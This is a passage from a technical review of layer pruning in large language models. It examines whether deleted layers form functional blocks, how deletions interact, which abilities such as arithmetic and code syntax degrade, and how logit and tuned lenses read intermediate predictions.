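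Without recovery training, the loss on ordinary text rose sharply at about the same points as accuracy fell. With recovery training, it rose slowly and steadily through those points, and in Llama-2-70B it continued to do so until at least 80% of the layers were removed. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test can therefore fall suddenly while the model's predictions of ordinary text worsen gradually.

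They also tried a simpler rule that required no measurements, which was to keep the last layer and delete as many layers as needed directly below it. After recovery training, this worked nearly as well as using angular distance to choose which block of consecutive layers to delete.

### Better scores, and what they depend on

Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single middle layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and compared the accuracy each model lost with the layers' cosine scores. The correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. An exact match among 28 layers is a demanding standard, but a random ranking would be wrong only slightly more often, in 96.4% of cases. Under the study's looser standard, which ignores small errors, cosine similarity still failed in 53.6% of cases.

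They then pruned a quarter of Llama-3-8B without recovery training, using greedy removal based on lost accuracy. The average on eight benchmarks fell from 70.0 to 65.0, compared with 60.1 when removal was based on cosine similarity and 47.1 when it was based on perplexity. But their calibration set contained training questions from the same eight benchmarks. When they calibrated the accuracy rule on general web text instead, the average was 50.2. Cosine similarity scored about 60 across the calibration sets they tried.

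On MMLU, the pruned model scored 63.0 when the accuracy rule used MMLU's own training questions, 58.0 when it used questions from all eight benchmarks and 44.8 when it used easy science questions. The intact model scored 65.1. Each pruned version was missing the same number of layers, so the differences came from which layers the rule chose. A layer can be expendable for one test but needed for another. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo, for instance, removed about 41% of its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems but only about 1% on a set of programming tasks.

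This doesn't rule out blocks, since a model with a reasoning module could presumably lose that module without doing worse on a test that needs no reasoning. But it means that no single ranking of layers can show where the blocks are. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, reports that Kim and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that changing the calibration objective can substantially change which layers of Llama and Qwen models appear redundant.

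A good score after light pruning and recovery training is weak evidence of which layers the original model needed. When Hinostroza and colleagues retrained models after removing a quarter of the layers, even random deletion gave competitive results. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score, the accuracy rule reached 60.5 and cosine similarity 59.6. The choice of layers mattered more when half were removed. The accuracy rule then scored 42.2, cosine similarity 31.2 and random deletion 20.5.

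Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, base their choice on the similarity between every pair of layers' inputs. They summarise a model by

RLS = −log₂(S̄)

where S̄ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B the score is 1.149, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.45. In Qwen3-8B it is 0.685, or an average of 0.62, so even layers that are far apart in Qwen3-8B receive fairly similar vectors. The method divides the layers into two to four clusters, using more clusters when the score is low. It removes one layer from each cluster and then takes the rest from whichever cluster has the most similar layers left.

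Yun and colleagues removed 7 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers without recovery training. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 67.8 to 57.2, practically the same as the 57.1 they measured for ShortGPT's rule. Their method had a clearer advantage on Qwen3-8B, where removing 7 of 36 layers reduced the average from 68.1 to 56.7, compared with 51.5 for ShortGPT's rule. Perplexity rose from 13.7 in the intact model to 27.9 with their method and 262.7 with ShortGPT's.

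Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Scalpel*, automated the choice of an unbroken run. They fix its length n and learn its starting layer a by gradient descent. During the search, each layer i has a weight

m(i) = 1 − σ(k(i − a)) · σ(−k(i − a − n + 1))

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and k, normally 5, sets how steep the edges are. The weight is close to 0 inside the run, which bypasses those layers, and close to 1 outside it. The search moves the run to wherever the model's predictions change least. The method then deletes the layers and retrains only the two layers on either side of the gap. With a quarter of the layers gone, Llama2-7B kept 87% of its average score on seven benchmarks and Llama2-13B kept 92%.

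The recovery method contributed to these results. In a separate comparison on Llama2-13B, retraining the two neighbouring layers gave an average of 54.1, compared with 51.7 for a standard lightweight method applied to the whole model. Lu and colleagues also report a large lead over other methods on Llama3-70B, but this comparison is unreliable because five rows of its scores are identical to those for Llama3.1-8B.

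More extensive retraining can recover more of the lost performance. *E³-Pruner* (Yuan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) learns which layers to delete while also training the weights, and teaches the pruned model to imitate the original. It removed a quarter of the layers of Qwen3-32B, and after training on half a billion tokens, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell only from 96.8 to 96.0. A model with three-quarters of the layers can evidently solve these problems, but the deleted layers may still have contributed in the original, because the remaining ones could have learned to perform their function during training.

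The results below come from different tests, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Work | Model | Layers removed | Recovery training | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | Llama2-13B | 10 of 40 | None | 92% on 13 benchmarks |
| Hinostroza and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 25% | None | 93% on eight benchmarks |
| Yun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | None | 84% on nine benchmarks |
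| Yun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | None | 83% on nine benchmarks |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama2-13B | 25% | Two layers beside the gap | 92% on seven benchmarks |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 25% | 0.5 billion tokens | 99% on MATH-500 |

### How deletions interact

Rules that score layers one at a time assume that the harm from separate deletions adds up. Often it doesn't. Let Δ(i) be the rise in loss from deleting layer i, and Δ(i, j) the rise from deleting layers i and j together. Their interaction is

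I(i, j) = Δ(i, j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

Suppose that deleting either of two layers raises the loss by 0.1, but deleting both raises it by 1.0. The interaction is +0.8, which suggests that each layer can substitute for the other. Now suppose that deleting either layer, or both, raises the loss by 0.5. The interaction is −0.5. The two layers work as a pair, and deleting one also removes the other's contribution.

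A discrete block would be an extreme case of negative interaction, because removing any one of its m layers would do as much damage as removing all of them. If that damage is c, the damage from removing the layers together minus the sum of the damage from removing each one alone is c − mc, or −(m − 1)c. For a block of five layers with c = 0.5, this is −2.0. If the layers instead compensate for one another, the result should be positive.

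Interaction is closely related to the effect of swapping layers. In the earlier example of layers 3 and 4, J₄f₃(x) was the part of layer 4's output that depends on layer 3. Deleting either layer removes this term, so the sum of the two separate changes counts it twice, but deleting both layers removes it only once. If layer 4 hardly responds to layer 3, the term is small, and the two separate changes to the stream roughly add up to the change from deleting both. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that computations in the second half of the layers depend very little on one another, which may help explain why late layers can often be removed together.

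Deleting both layers may still change the loss by a different amount than the sum of the changes from deleting each alone, because the outputs of later layers change with the altered stream and the loss is not a linear function of it. For example, the correct answer might have a big enough lead to stay ranked first after either deletion but not after both. Two layers can therefore interact in their effect on the loss without exchanging any information.

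*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the least harmful pair of layers to delete doesn't include the least harmful single layer. In a language model tested on text from books, deleting layer 27 alone gave the lowest perplexity, 14.98, followed by layer 10 at 14.99 and layer 11 at 15.02. Greedy removal would therefore delete layer 27 and then layer 10, which gives a perplexity of 15.45. Deleting layers 10 and 11 instead gives 15.43.

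We can't calculate either pair's interaction from these figures because they don't include the intact model's perplexity, but we can compare the pairs because that number cancels out. The interaction between neighbouring layers 10 and 11 is about 0.06 perplexity points lower than the interaction between layers 10 and 27. A pair that works together would produce a difference in this direction, but this difference is tiny and comes from a single example without a margin of error.

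Ding and colleagues also tracked how the ranking of the remaining layers changed with each deletion. After a single deletion, early and late layers mostly kept their places, but the ranks of the middle layers changed a lot. Further deletions made the changes larger. Ng's block and many of the other claimed circuits lie in the middle of the stack, so measurements on one layer at a time are least reliable for the layers most relevant to this question.

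Their method uses the Shapley value, a way to divide a group's winnings among its members in game theory. A layer's Shapley value is its average contribution across the possible sets of other layers. Calculating it exactly for a 32-layer model would require results for all 2³² selections of layers, more than 4 billion. Instead, they tested 8,000 random selections and trained a small network to predict the perplexity of others. The network explained about 94% of the variation in perplexity among selections similar to those it was trained on, but only 25% when many of the selections kept far fewer layers.

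Averaging over many selections takes interactions between layers into account, but it gives each layer a single number, which can't show whether its neighbours compensate for its removal or depend on it. A direct test for blocks would need the loss from deleting each set of layers together. A claimed five-layer circuit has only 31 such sets, including the whole circuit, so the test would take fairly little compute.

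### Do the removed layers have natural borders?

The pruning rules of Gromov and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues can only remove consecutive layers, so an unbroken run of removed layers can't be evidence that the model contains a block there.

Lu and colleagues report that their search ended in a similar region of Llama2-7B whether it started at layer 10, 23 or 31. This suggests that there is one part of the stack where removing a run of that length does the least harm. It doesn't show that the region has a natural length, because they set the length in advance. The search is also a poor test of whether the region has sharp boundaries, because when the run starts exactly at a whole layer, the formula gives its first and last layers a weight of about 0.5, so they are only half deleted during the search.

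ShortGPT's rule is free to pick scattered layers, but it usually picks a run anyway. Ding and colleagues list the layers that several methods removed from Llama-2-7B:

| Layers removed | ShortGPT's rule | *SLEB* | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25–27 | 14, 15, 24 | 11, 21, 23 |
| 6 | 24–29 | 13–15, 22, 24, 25 | 11, 12, 18, 21, 23, 24 |
| 9 | 21–29 | 8, 12–15, 22–25 | 10–12, 18, 21, 23–25, 27 |
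| 12 | 19–30 | 7, 8, 12–15, 21–25, 29 | 8–12, 14, 18, 21, 23–25, 27 |

ShortGPT's rule probably picks runs of adjacent layers because neighbouring layers have similar scores. If Block Influence falls smoothly to a minimum at around layer 26 and then rises again, the layers with the lowest scores will be next to each other. The run widens at both ends as more layers are removed, from 25–27 to 19–30, whereas a natural block should have at least one edge that stays in place.

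Yun and colleagues' method removed layers in the same pattern. To remove seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B, it took layer 10 and layers 22–27, and to remove nine, it also took layers 21 and 28. In Qwen3-8B, it took layers 3, 11, 20 and 29–32 to remove seven, and added layers 28 and 33 to remove nine. It removes isolated layers because it takes at least one layer from every cluster, and it removes a run of late layers because neighbouring ones are so similar.

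Other rules select runs of layers elsewhere in the model. Yun and colleagues also tested Shortened LLaMA, which chooses layers by perplexity and removed layers 8–12, 25 and 26 from Llama-3.1-8B. This gave lower perplexity than their own choice (18.6 against 42.0), but also lower average accuracy (49.4 against 57.2). If 22–27 and 8–12 were both natural blocks, we would need to explain why each rule selected only one of them. It seems more likely that the two rules measure different things, both of which vary gradually with depth.

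The results for three deleted layers come closest to testing the prediction about whole blocks, because three is within the typical size of the circuits Panuganti reported. Deleting layers 25–27 from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles to 16.7 and lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 61.9 to 57.1. Deleting layers 11, 21 and 23 gave a perplexity of 14.7 and an accuracy of 57.8, and deleting 14, 15 and 24 gave 14.2 and 56.4. Layers 11 and 21 are too far apart to share a block of three to five layers, so deleting both should have broken at least two blocks, yet deleting 11, 21 and 23 did no more harm than deleting the three neighbouring layers.

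Removing nine consecutive layers gave a perplexity of 82.0, while the two scattered selections of nine gave 24.6 and 27.5. Accuracy remained similar across all three. The perplexity comparison isn't entirely fair, because the scattered layers were chosen by their effect on the model's predictions. Layers 25–27 may also be parts of two blocks rather than one whole block, and the accuracy tests are mostly multiple-choice questions that need little step-by-step reasoning. Still, if every layer in a small block were essential to it, we would expect scattered deletions to do clearly more harm than consecutive ones, and these results don't show that.

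Numbers from different papers are harder to compare. Ding and colleagues removed nine layers from Llama-3-8B with *SLEB*'s method and measured an average perplexity of about 76 on three sets of text. Yun and colleagues did the same with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and got 769 on texts from the same three sources. The method chose mostly different layers in the two experiments. Differences in the calibration texts or the code may explain this, but either way the choice of layers is less stable than it should be if the layers formed fixed blocks.

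Removing some contiguous runs of layers also does a surprising amount of harm. Yun and colleagues tested LLM-Streamline, another method that removes a single run, on Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy was 42.6 with seven layers removed but 52.0 with nine removed. Perhaps the seven-layer run contained a layer that the model can't do without, and the nine-layer run was elsewhere. Or the nine-layer run may have included the shorter one, and removing the extra layers undid some of the damage. Position matters in both explanations, but only the second would suggest that layers depend on one another.

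The abrupt falls in MMLU accuracy that Gromov and colleagues found might occur when the gap left by pruning grows enough to reach a boundary between functional blocks. Assuming the gap extended almost to the top of the stack, as it usually did, its lower edge was about halfway up the Llama-2 models, two-thirds of the way up Mistral-7B and four-fifths of the way up the Qwen models when accuracy collapsed. The Llama-2 depth is roughly where Lad and colleagues saw neighbouring layers become more specialised in other models. The Mistral and Qwen depths don't match, though each family could have its own boundary. The collapse could equally come from a mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap, which grows as more layers are removed until the upper layer can no longer use its input.

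Qwen3-8B offers a better comparison because Westerhoff and colleagues found a border at about layer 25, above which removing layers did little harm. Yun and colleagues' method removed a late run of layers, 29–32 or 28–33, entirely above that border. Shortened LLaMA mostly removed layers between 15 and 21, below the border, and its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 54.9 against 56.7 for Yun and colleagues' method. The results from two different approaches therefore suggest that this model has a broad upper region where deletions do relatively little harm to multiple-choice answers, though neither approach found a unit of a few layers within it.

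## Which abilities does a model lose when layers are removed?

Most pruning results come from multiple-choice tests, which can understate the damage to a model. The model only has to rank the right answer above a few alternatives, once. If the right answer normally leads by a wide margin, a deletion can shrink that lead a lot without changing the score. A written solution to a mathematics problem needs many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A drop in per-step accuracy from 99% to 97% would therefore lower the score by two points on single-step questions, but from about 61% to about 22% on 50-step problems.

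Real steps aren't independent. A model may correct an earlier mistake, which makes long answers more reliable than the formula predicts, or one mistake may lead to others. Still, the example shows why a collapse in mathematics scores after a layer is deleted doesn't prove that the layer specialised in reasoning. The layer might contribute a little to every token the model writes, and the effect of losing it would build up over a long answer.

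### The same questions, scored in different ways

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that which layer deletions hurt a model's score depends on how the model has to answer. The researchers deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two compare the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, without having it write anything. In the third, the model writes until it reaches an answer. With the first two methods, only deletions in the earliest layers did much harm. When the models had to write, deletions in the middle and later layers also caused substantial drops.

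The questions were the same each time, so they required the same knowledge. Some of the extra damage may have little to do with that knowledge, because a model scores nothing if it writes the right answer in an unexpected form or never gets to it.

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. However, they tested knowledge and retrieval mostly by comparing probabilities, and reasoning by having models write out solutions to GSM8K problems. In their MMLU results, later layers look more important when models write answers to the same questions, so the difference between knowledge and reasoning may be partly due to the scoring methods.

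Their comparison of HellaSwag with MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, avoids this difficulty because Llama-3.1-8B wrote nothing in either test. On HellaSwag, deleting early layers cut accuracy by up to 30 points, while deleting middle or late layers made almost no difference or helped slightly. On MathQA, deleting early layers cut accuracy by up to 6 points, and the losses continued into the middle layers. Errors in written steps can't explain this difference, so some middle layers seem to matter more for mathematics. But the effects are small, and the two tests weren't matched for difficulty. The smaller losses on MathQA also don't mean that early layers matter less for mathematics, since a deletion can only remove the accuracy the model had above guessing.

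### Arithmetic, brackets and repetition

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested the models' written answers on GSM8K (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming) and XSum (very short news summaries). Some deletions, such as those of early layers in Qwen and some deeper layers in Llama, had little effect, but others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming. The summaries stayed largely stable unless the deletion damaged the model's writing in general. By itself, this difference is weak evidence that layers specialise, because one wrong word usually does little harm to a summary, whereas a wrong digit ruins a calculation and a wrong bracket stops a program from running.

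Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition in the output and found that it explains only some of these failures, although earlier researchers had mostly blamed it. Deleting early or late layers often made the text repetitive, but in Qwen and Llama the text remained fluent around the deletions that most harmed mathematics and programming. By contrast, after layer 24 was deleted, Mistral gave a valid answer and then produced rambling text, with no corresponding loss in its test scores.

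The fluent answers often contained bad arithmetic. In one problem, a pruned model planned the solution correctly but gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548. To test arithmetic without long answers, in which errors can compound from one written step to the next, Shrestha and colleagues asked 200 questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", and checked only the first token of each answer. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy, and these deletions corresponded to those that lowered GSM8K scores. This is the study's best evidence that particular layers contribute to calculation itself.

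Programming failed in a similar way. Without layer 23, Qwen produced many more programs with unbalanced brackets. In one example, a pruned model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one.

Shrestha and colleagues then deleted a quarter of the layers by Block Influence and gave the models recovery training on answers that the unpruned versions had written. The models kept these percentages of their original scores (MBPP+ is a second set of programming tasks):

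| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |

All three models kept more of their multiple-choice scores than of their average score on the written tasks, but the written task that suffered most varied by model. Qwen remained good at summaries but lost two-thirds of its mathematics score, while Mistral kept 40% of its mathematics score and lost almost all of its summarisation score. When Shrestha and colleagues removed Llama's last layers instead and used the same training data, Llama kept 63% of its mathematics score but only 3% of its summarisation score. Where summarisation scores were this low, the models may have written usable summaries and then failed to stop, as Mistral did without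 layer 24.

Further training aimed directly at mathematics recovered more of the lost ability, but not all of it. Shrestha and colleagues trained all the weights of the pruned models on about 54,000 solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama then scored 51.5%, down from 79.3% before pruning, Qwen 65.2%, down from 89.4%, and Mistral only 11.3%, down from 46.1%. Before this training, the pruned Qwen model had scored 2.1%, even though they had chosen its seven deleted layers for having the least effect on GSM8K training problems. They also tested Minitron, a public model that has half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and was trained on about 94 billion tokens after the deletion. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and was still poor at single-digit arithmetic.

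They don't claim that full recovery is impossible. Yuan and colleagues pruned and retrained a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, and it came close to full recovery on MATH-500. The gap left after recovery training therefore depends heavily on the model and the method.

### Longer reasoning and repetitive loops

Reasoning models often do better when they can write more before they answer, an effect called test-time scaling. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how this effect changes when a model has one to three fewer layers. They used Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, and allowed between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Their hardest test was AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. They shortened the models in three ways: deleting layers by Block Influence, deleting from the top while keeping the last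 layer, and merging neighbouring layers.

With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B averaged 35.2% on AIME24 across the three methods at the smallest allowance and 44.8% at the largest. With two removed, it averaged 7.8% and 14.8%. Other runs in the paper with the same settings and the largest allowance scored 43.3% and 47.8% with one layer removed, and 14.4% and 17.8% with two. Removing the second layer therefore lowered accuracy by far more than the scores varied between runs.

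With two layers missing, the model still gained an average of 7 points from the larger reasoning allowance, compared with about 10 with one missing. This suggests a milder effect than Wang and colleagues describe, since they conclude that losing two layers destroys the benefit of longer reasoning. The removals mainly lowered the model's accuracy at every reasoning length. The smaller s1.1-7B lost much of the benefit after a single removal.

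In many of the failed answers, the model repeated itself. In one, s1.1-7B correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if any 30-word sequence appeared at least ten times. s1.1-7B looped in 30% of its answers when intact and in 77–97% after one removal, depending on the method. Qwen3-8B looped in 10% of its answers when intact and in 40% and 53% with the two deletion methods, but in only 3% after a merger.

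Very slight damage could cause looping on this scale. In an answer of 8,000 tokens, a constant risk of about 1 in 22,000 per token gives a 30% chance of looping. A risk of 1 in 4,500 gives 83%, the rate s1.1-7B reached after losing one layer chosen by Block Influence. A layer that reduced this risk fivefold would look indispensable on AIME24 and nearly useless on a multiple-choice test, even if it had no mechanism specific to reasoning.

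Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the loops, but Wang and colleagues found that it did not restore the original performance. In the problem whose answer depended on the prime 17, the fine-tuned model no longer repeated itself, but it used 11 instead and gave the wrong final answer.

### Are the critical layers in the same place?

Wang and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, found that almost all of them mattered for AIME24, and concluded that reasoning is spread widely across the stack. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They deleted single layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. The models needed their first layers to write coherent text at all. Among the other layers, the most damaging to remove were layer 23 in Qwen and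 layers 15 and 18 in Llama, which reduced accuracy by as much as 60–80%. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the largest drops were 10–30%, and no layer stood out.

The two conclusions are compatible. Since s1.1-7B comes from the same Qwen model, the length and difficulty of the test may account for much of the difference. Suppose that deleting a layer lowers the accuracy of each step from 99% to 98.5%. The success rate on a five-step problem falls from 95% to 93%, but on a 200-step problem it falls from 13% to 5%, a drop of nearly two-thirds. A short test therefore detects only the layers whose removal does severe damage, while many layers look critical on a long one.

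Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers in four versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, and one trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The critical layers were also the same at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500. This is good evidence that these layers have a stable role, which the models acquired in their original training.

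The function of these layers is less clear. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out that a reader covers 0.4 pages per minute and that it should divide 120 pages by 0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. As in the chicken problem, the error was in the calculation rather than the plan. The same layer also helps Qwen balance brackets in programs, so "mathematics layer" is too narrow a name. Nothing in these examples suggests that the layer determines how to solve a problem. It might do something that both tasks need, such as picking an exact symbol when a similar one would be wrong.

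The critical layers also don't occur in consecutive runs, although the layers of a block should. In Llama, layers 16 and 17 are less critical than the layers on either side. In Qwen, deleting layers near layer 23 also did harm, but less than deleting layer 23 itself, so the effect fades gradually with distance. The critical layers also differ in which sublayers matter. At layer 18 of Llama, deleting the feed-forward sublayer alone did about as much harm as deleting the whole layer, while deleting attention did very little. Both sublayers contributed at layer 15 of Llama and layer 23 of Qwen.

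Song and colleagues found three isolated critical layers in Qwen3-8B (6, 23 and 35), whose removal lowered GSM8K scores by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Layer 23 is also critical in Qwen2.5-7B, but it is about four-fifths of the way up that model's 28 layers and less than two-thirds of the way up Qwen3-8B's 36. Llama's critical layers are near the middle, as is layer 16 of OLMo, which Hinostroza and colleagues found essential on many tasks. The critical layers in these models have no common position, even as a share of depth. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, concludes that knowledge lies mainly in lower layers and that reasoning operates in higher ones, but layer 6 of Qwen3-8B doesn't fit that division and Llama's critical layers fit it only loosely.

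Layer 6 is also where Westerhoff and colleagues found a border. If both studies number layers the same way, the border may appear because this one layer is indispensable rather than because a module ends there.

Removing certain single attention heads from layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call these "reasoning heads", but no later layer can build on the last layer's output, which goes straight to the unembedding and can only affect the choice of the next token. A head in this position might copy the right digit into the answer or keep the model from stopping too early. If so, removing it would ruin a solution that earlier layers had worked out correctly.

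### Deletions that raise a score

Removing some layers seems to improve a model's performance on certain tasks. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) deletes layers greedily for one task at a time, judging each deletion by accuracy on 500 to 1,500 questions from that task, and stops when accuracy falls too far. Across five models and nine benchmarks, without retraining, they report that the best shortened version consistently matched or beat the original. The most striking gain was on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of GSM8K problems with more than five premises, where removing one layer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 39.0% to 59.0%.

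Luck in choosing the layer can't explain a gain of that size. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 39%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. If all 32 single-layer deletions were equally good, the best one would still score about 4 or 5 points above average by chance. Chance could explain some of the smaller gains, such as 1.6 points for Llama on the harder ARC questions, if the same questions were used both to choose the layers and to measure the gain.

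Naim and colleagues suggest that some layers add noise that harms a particular task. Alternatively, the deletion may change how the model answers. Llama may already have been able to solve many of the problems but failed to work through enough steps or to give the answer in the required format. If the shortened model calculates no better on the first-token arithmetic test from Shrestha and colleagues, the improvement probably comes from how it writes its solutions.

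The gains in mathematics disappeared as more layers were removed. Accuracy on GSM8K-Hard peaked early and then fell faster than accuracy on MMLU or the easier ARC questions, which held up under deeper pruning. A model can evidently have a layer that lowers its mathematics score and others that it needs to do mathematics.

### Double dissociation

If removing a layer damages mathematics but spares factual recall, mathematics may simply be the more fragile task. A difference in fragility cannot explain a double dissociation, in which removing layer A harms task 1 but not task 2, while removing layer B does the reverse. Even then, the tasks should start at similar accuracy and need answers of similar length. Otherwise, one deletion might make the model ramble, which harms long answers, while another disrupts its choice between lettered options, and the two effects would look like damage to separate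 abilities.

None of these layer-removal studies shows a double dissociation between tasks matched for difficulty and length. Nepal and colleagues found layers critical for mathematics but none critical for recall. They also told Qwen to reason step by step in mathematics and to answer trivia questions concisely. The original Llama model is a better comparison because its prompts for both tasks ended with an instruction to think step by step. But a trivia answer needs only one correct name, which the scoring accepted anywhere in the response.

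Song and colleagues compared HellaSwag and MathQA, whose answers had the same form, but the early layers mattered for both tasks, so the dissociation ran in only one direction. Hinostroza and colleagues also showed a dissociation in one direction, finding that deleting layer 14 from OLMo damaged mathematics and spared programming. Shrestha and colleagues found both directions for mathematics and controlled writing, but in different models. Certain deletions in Qwen and Llama harmed mathematics and left the text fluent, while one in Mistral caused rambling and left the mathematics score intact.

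Naim and colleagues' shortened models could be used to test whether mathematics and commonsense questions depend on different layers. They would if the version of Llama shortened for mathematics did badly on commonsense questions and the version shortened for commonsense did badly on mathematics. The test could compare the first-token arithmetic questions with factual questions that also have one-token answers and that the intact model gets right equally often.

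Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found double dissociations under roughly these conditions, but between sets of neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward sublayers. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In every task the model only had to predict the next token, and average accuracy ranged from 81% to 85% across the four domains.

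For each task, they wrote pairs of questions with a small difference that changes the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated the importance of neuron i as

(zᵢ − zᵢ′) · gᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's activity on the original question, zᵢ′ is its activity on the altered one, and gᵢ measures how strongly the neuron affects the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference and the answer depends on it. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with the values from the altered question, and measured the effect on every other task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in points:

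| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Removing a domain's own neurons hurt performance in that domain much more than removing another domain's neurons did, so general fragility can't explain the results. Shared vocabulary probably can't fully explain them either. GPT-2, which represents word meanings but couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but no clear separation among the three kinds of reasoning. However, the domains were matched only on average, and the method leaves out attention heads.

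These specialised sets of neurons don't form blocks of layers. Language neurons also appear in the early layers, but the neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning are concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers, even though the three sets share very few neurons. Deleting one of those layers would remove neurons from all three sets. A model could therefore have quite separate mechanisms for different kinds of reasoning that no experiment on whole layers could tell apart.

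## Can a model stop early or skip layers for some tokens?

Pruning removes a layer for every token, but a layer that is necessary for a digit in a calculation may contribute nothing to the comma after it. Early exit and layer skipping can run the layer for the digit and not for the comma. If layers form fixed modules, the points where tokens can exit without harming the output should cluster at the modules' borders, because running half a module would waste computation.

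### Reading a prediction partway up the stack

Early exit needs a way to turn an intermediate vector into a prediction. In 2020 a pseudonymous researcher introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's final rescaling N and its unembedding matrix U directly to the vector x(l):

logit lens = U · N(x(l))

final prediction = U · N(x(l) + Σ f_j(x(j)))

The lens leaves out the sum over layer l and all later layers. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction.

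Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens failed on several other models. On a sample passage, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. With a 4-bit gap, the lens typically gives the tokens the model actually predicts about one sixteenth of their final probability.

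There are two reasons for these failures. Leaving out the later layers also removes the constant part of their outputs, and the format of the vectors drifts with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned lens = U · N(A_l x(l) + b_l)

Here b_l replaces the missing constant, and the matrix A_l translates layer l's format into the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained A_l and b_l to match its final prediction. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens, and its predictions tended to improve smoothly with depth. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, with a small drop in prediction quality that grew as the layers' vectors became less alike. This looks more like gradual change than a series of modules, each with its own format.

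The training method limits what the tuned lens can show about early layers. If a vector contains little information about the next token, the best match to the final prediction is the model's average prediction, which ranks common words highest. Gupta and colleagues report early guesses in Pythia-6.9B, where over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. But the lens would produce much the same result if the early layers made no guess.

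### Why a readable answer may not be final

Almost 80% of those common first-layer predictions changed by the last layer. Answers can also change much later. When Pythia-6.9B answered four-option exam questions, the letters A to D reached the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers, but the top-ranked letter kept changing after that.

Gupta and colleagues checked this pattern without the lens. While the model answered an exam question, they replaced its vector at one layer with the vector from the same layer on a different task, which was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the vector in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in the later layers. The vector in those later layers already carried the set of possible answers, even though the choice between them was still open.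 This is good evidence for two broad stages in this kind of task, but it doesn't show smaller units within either stage.

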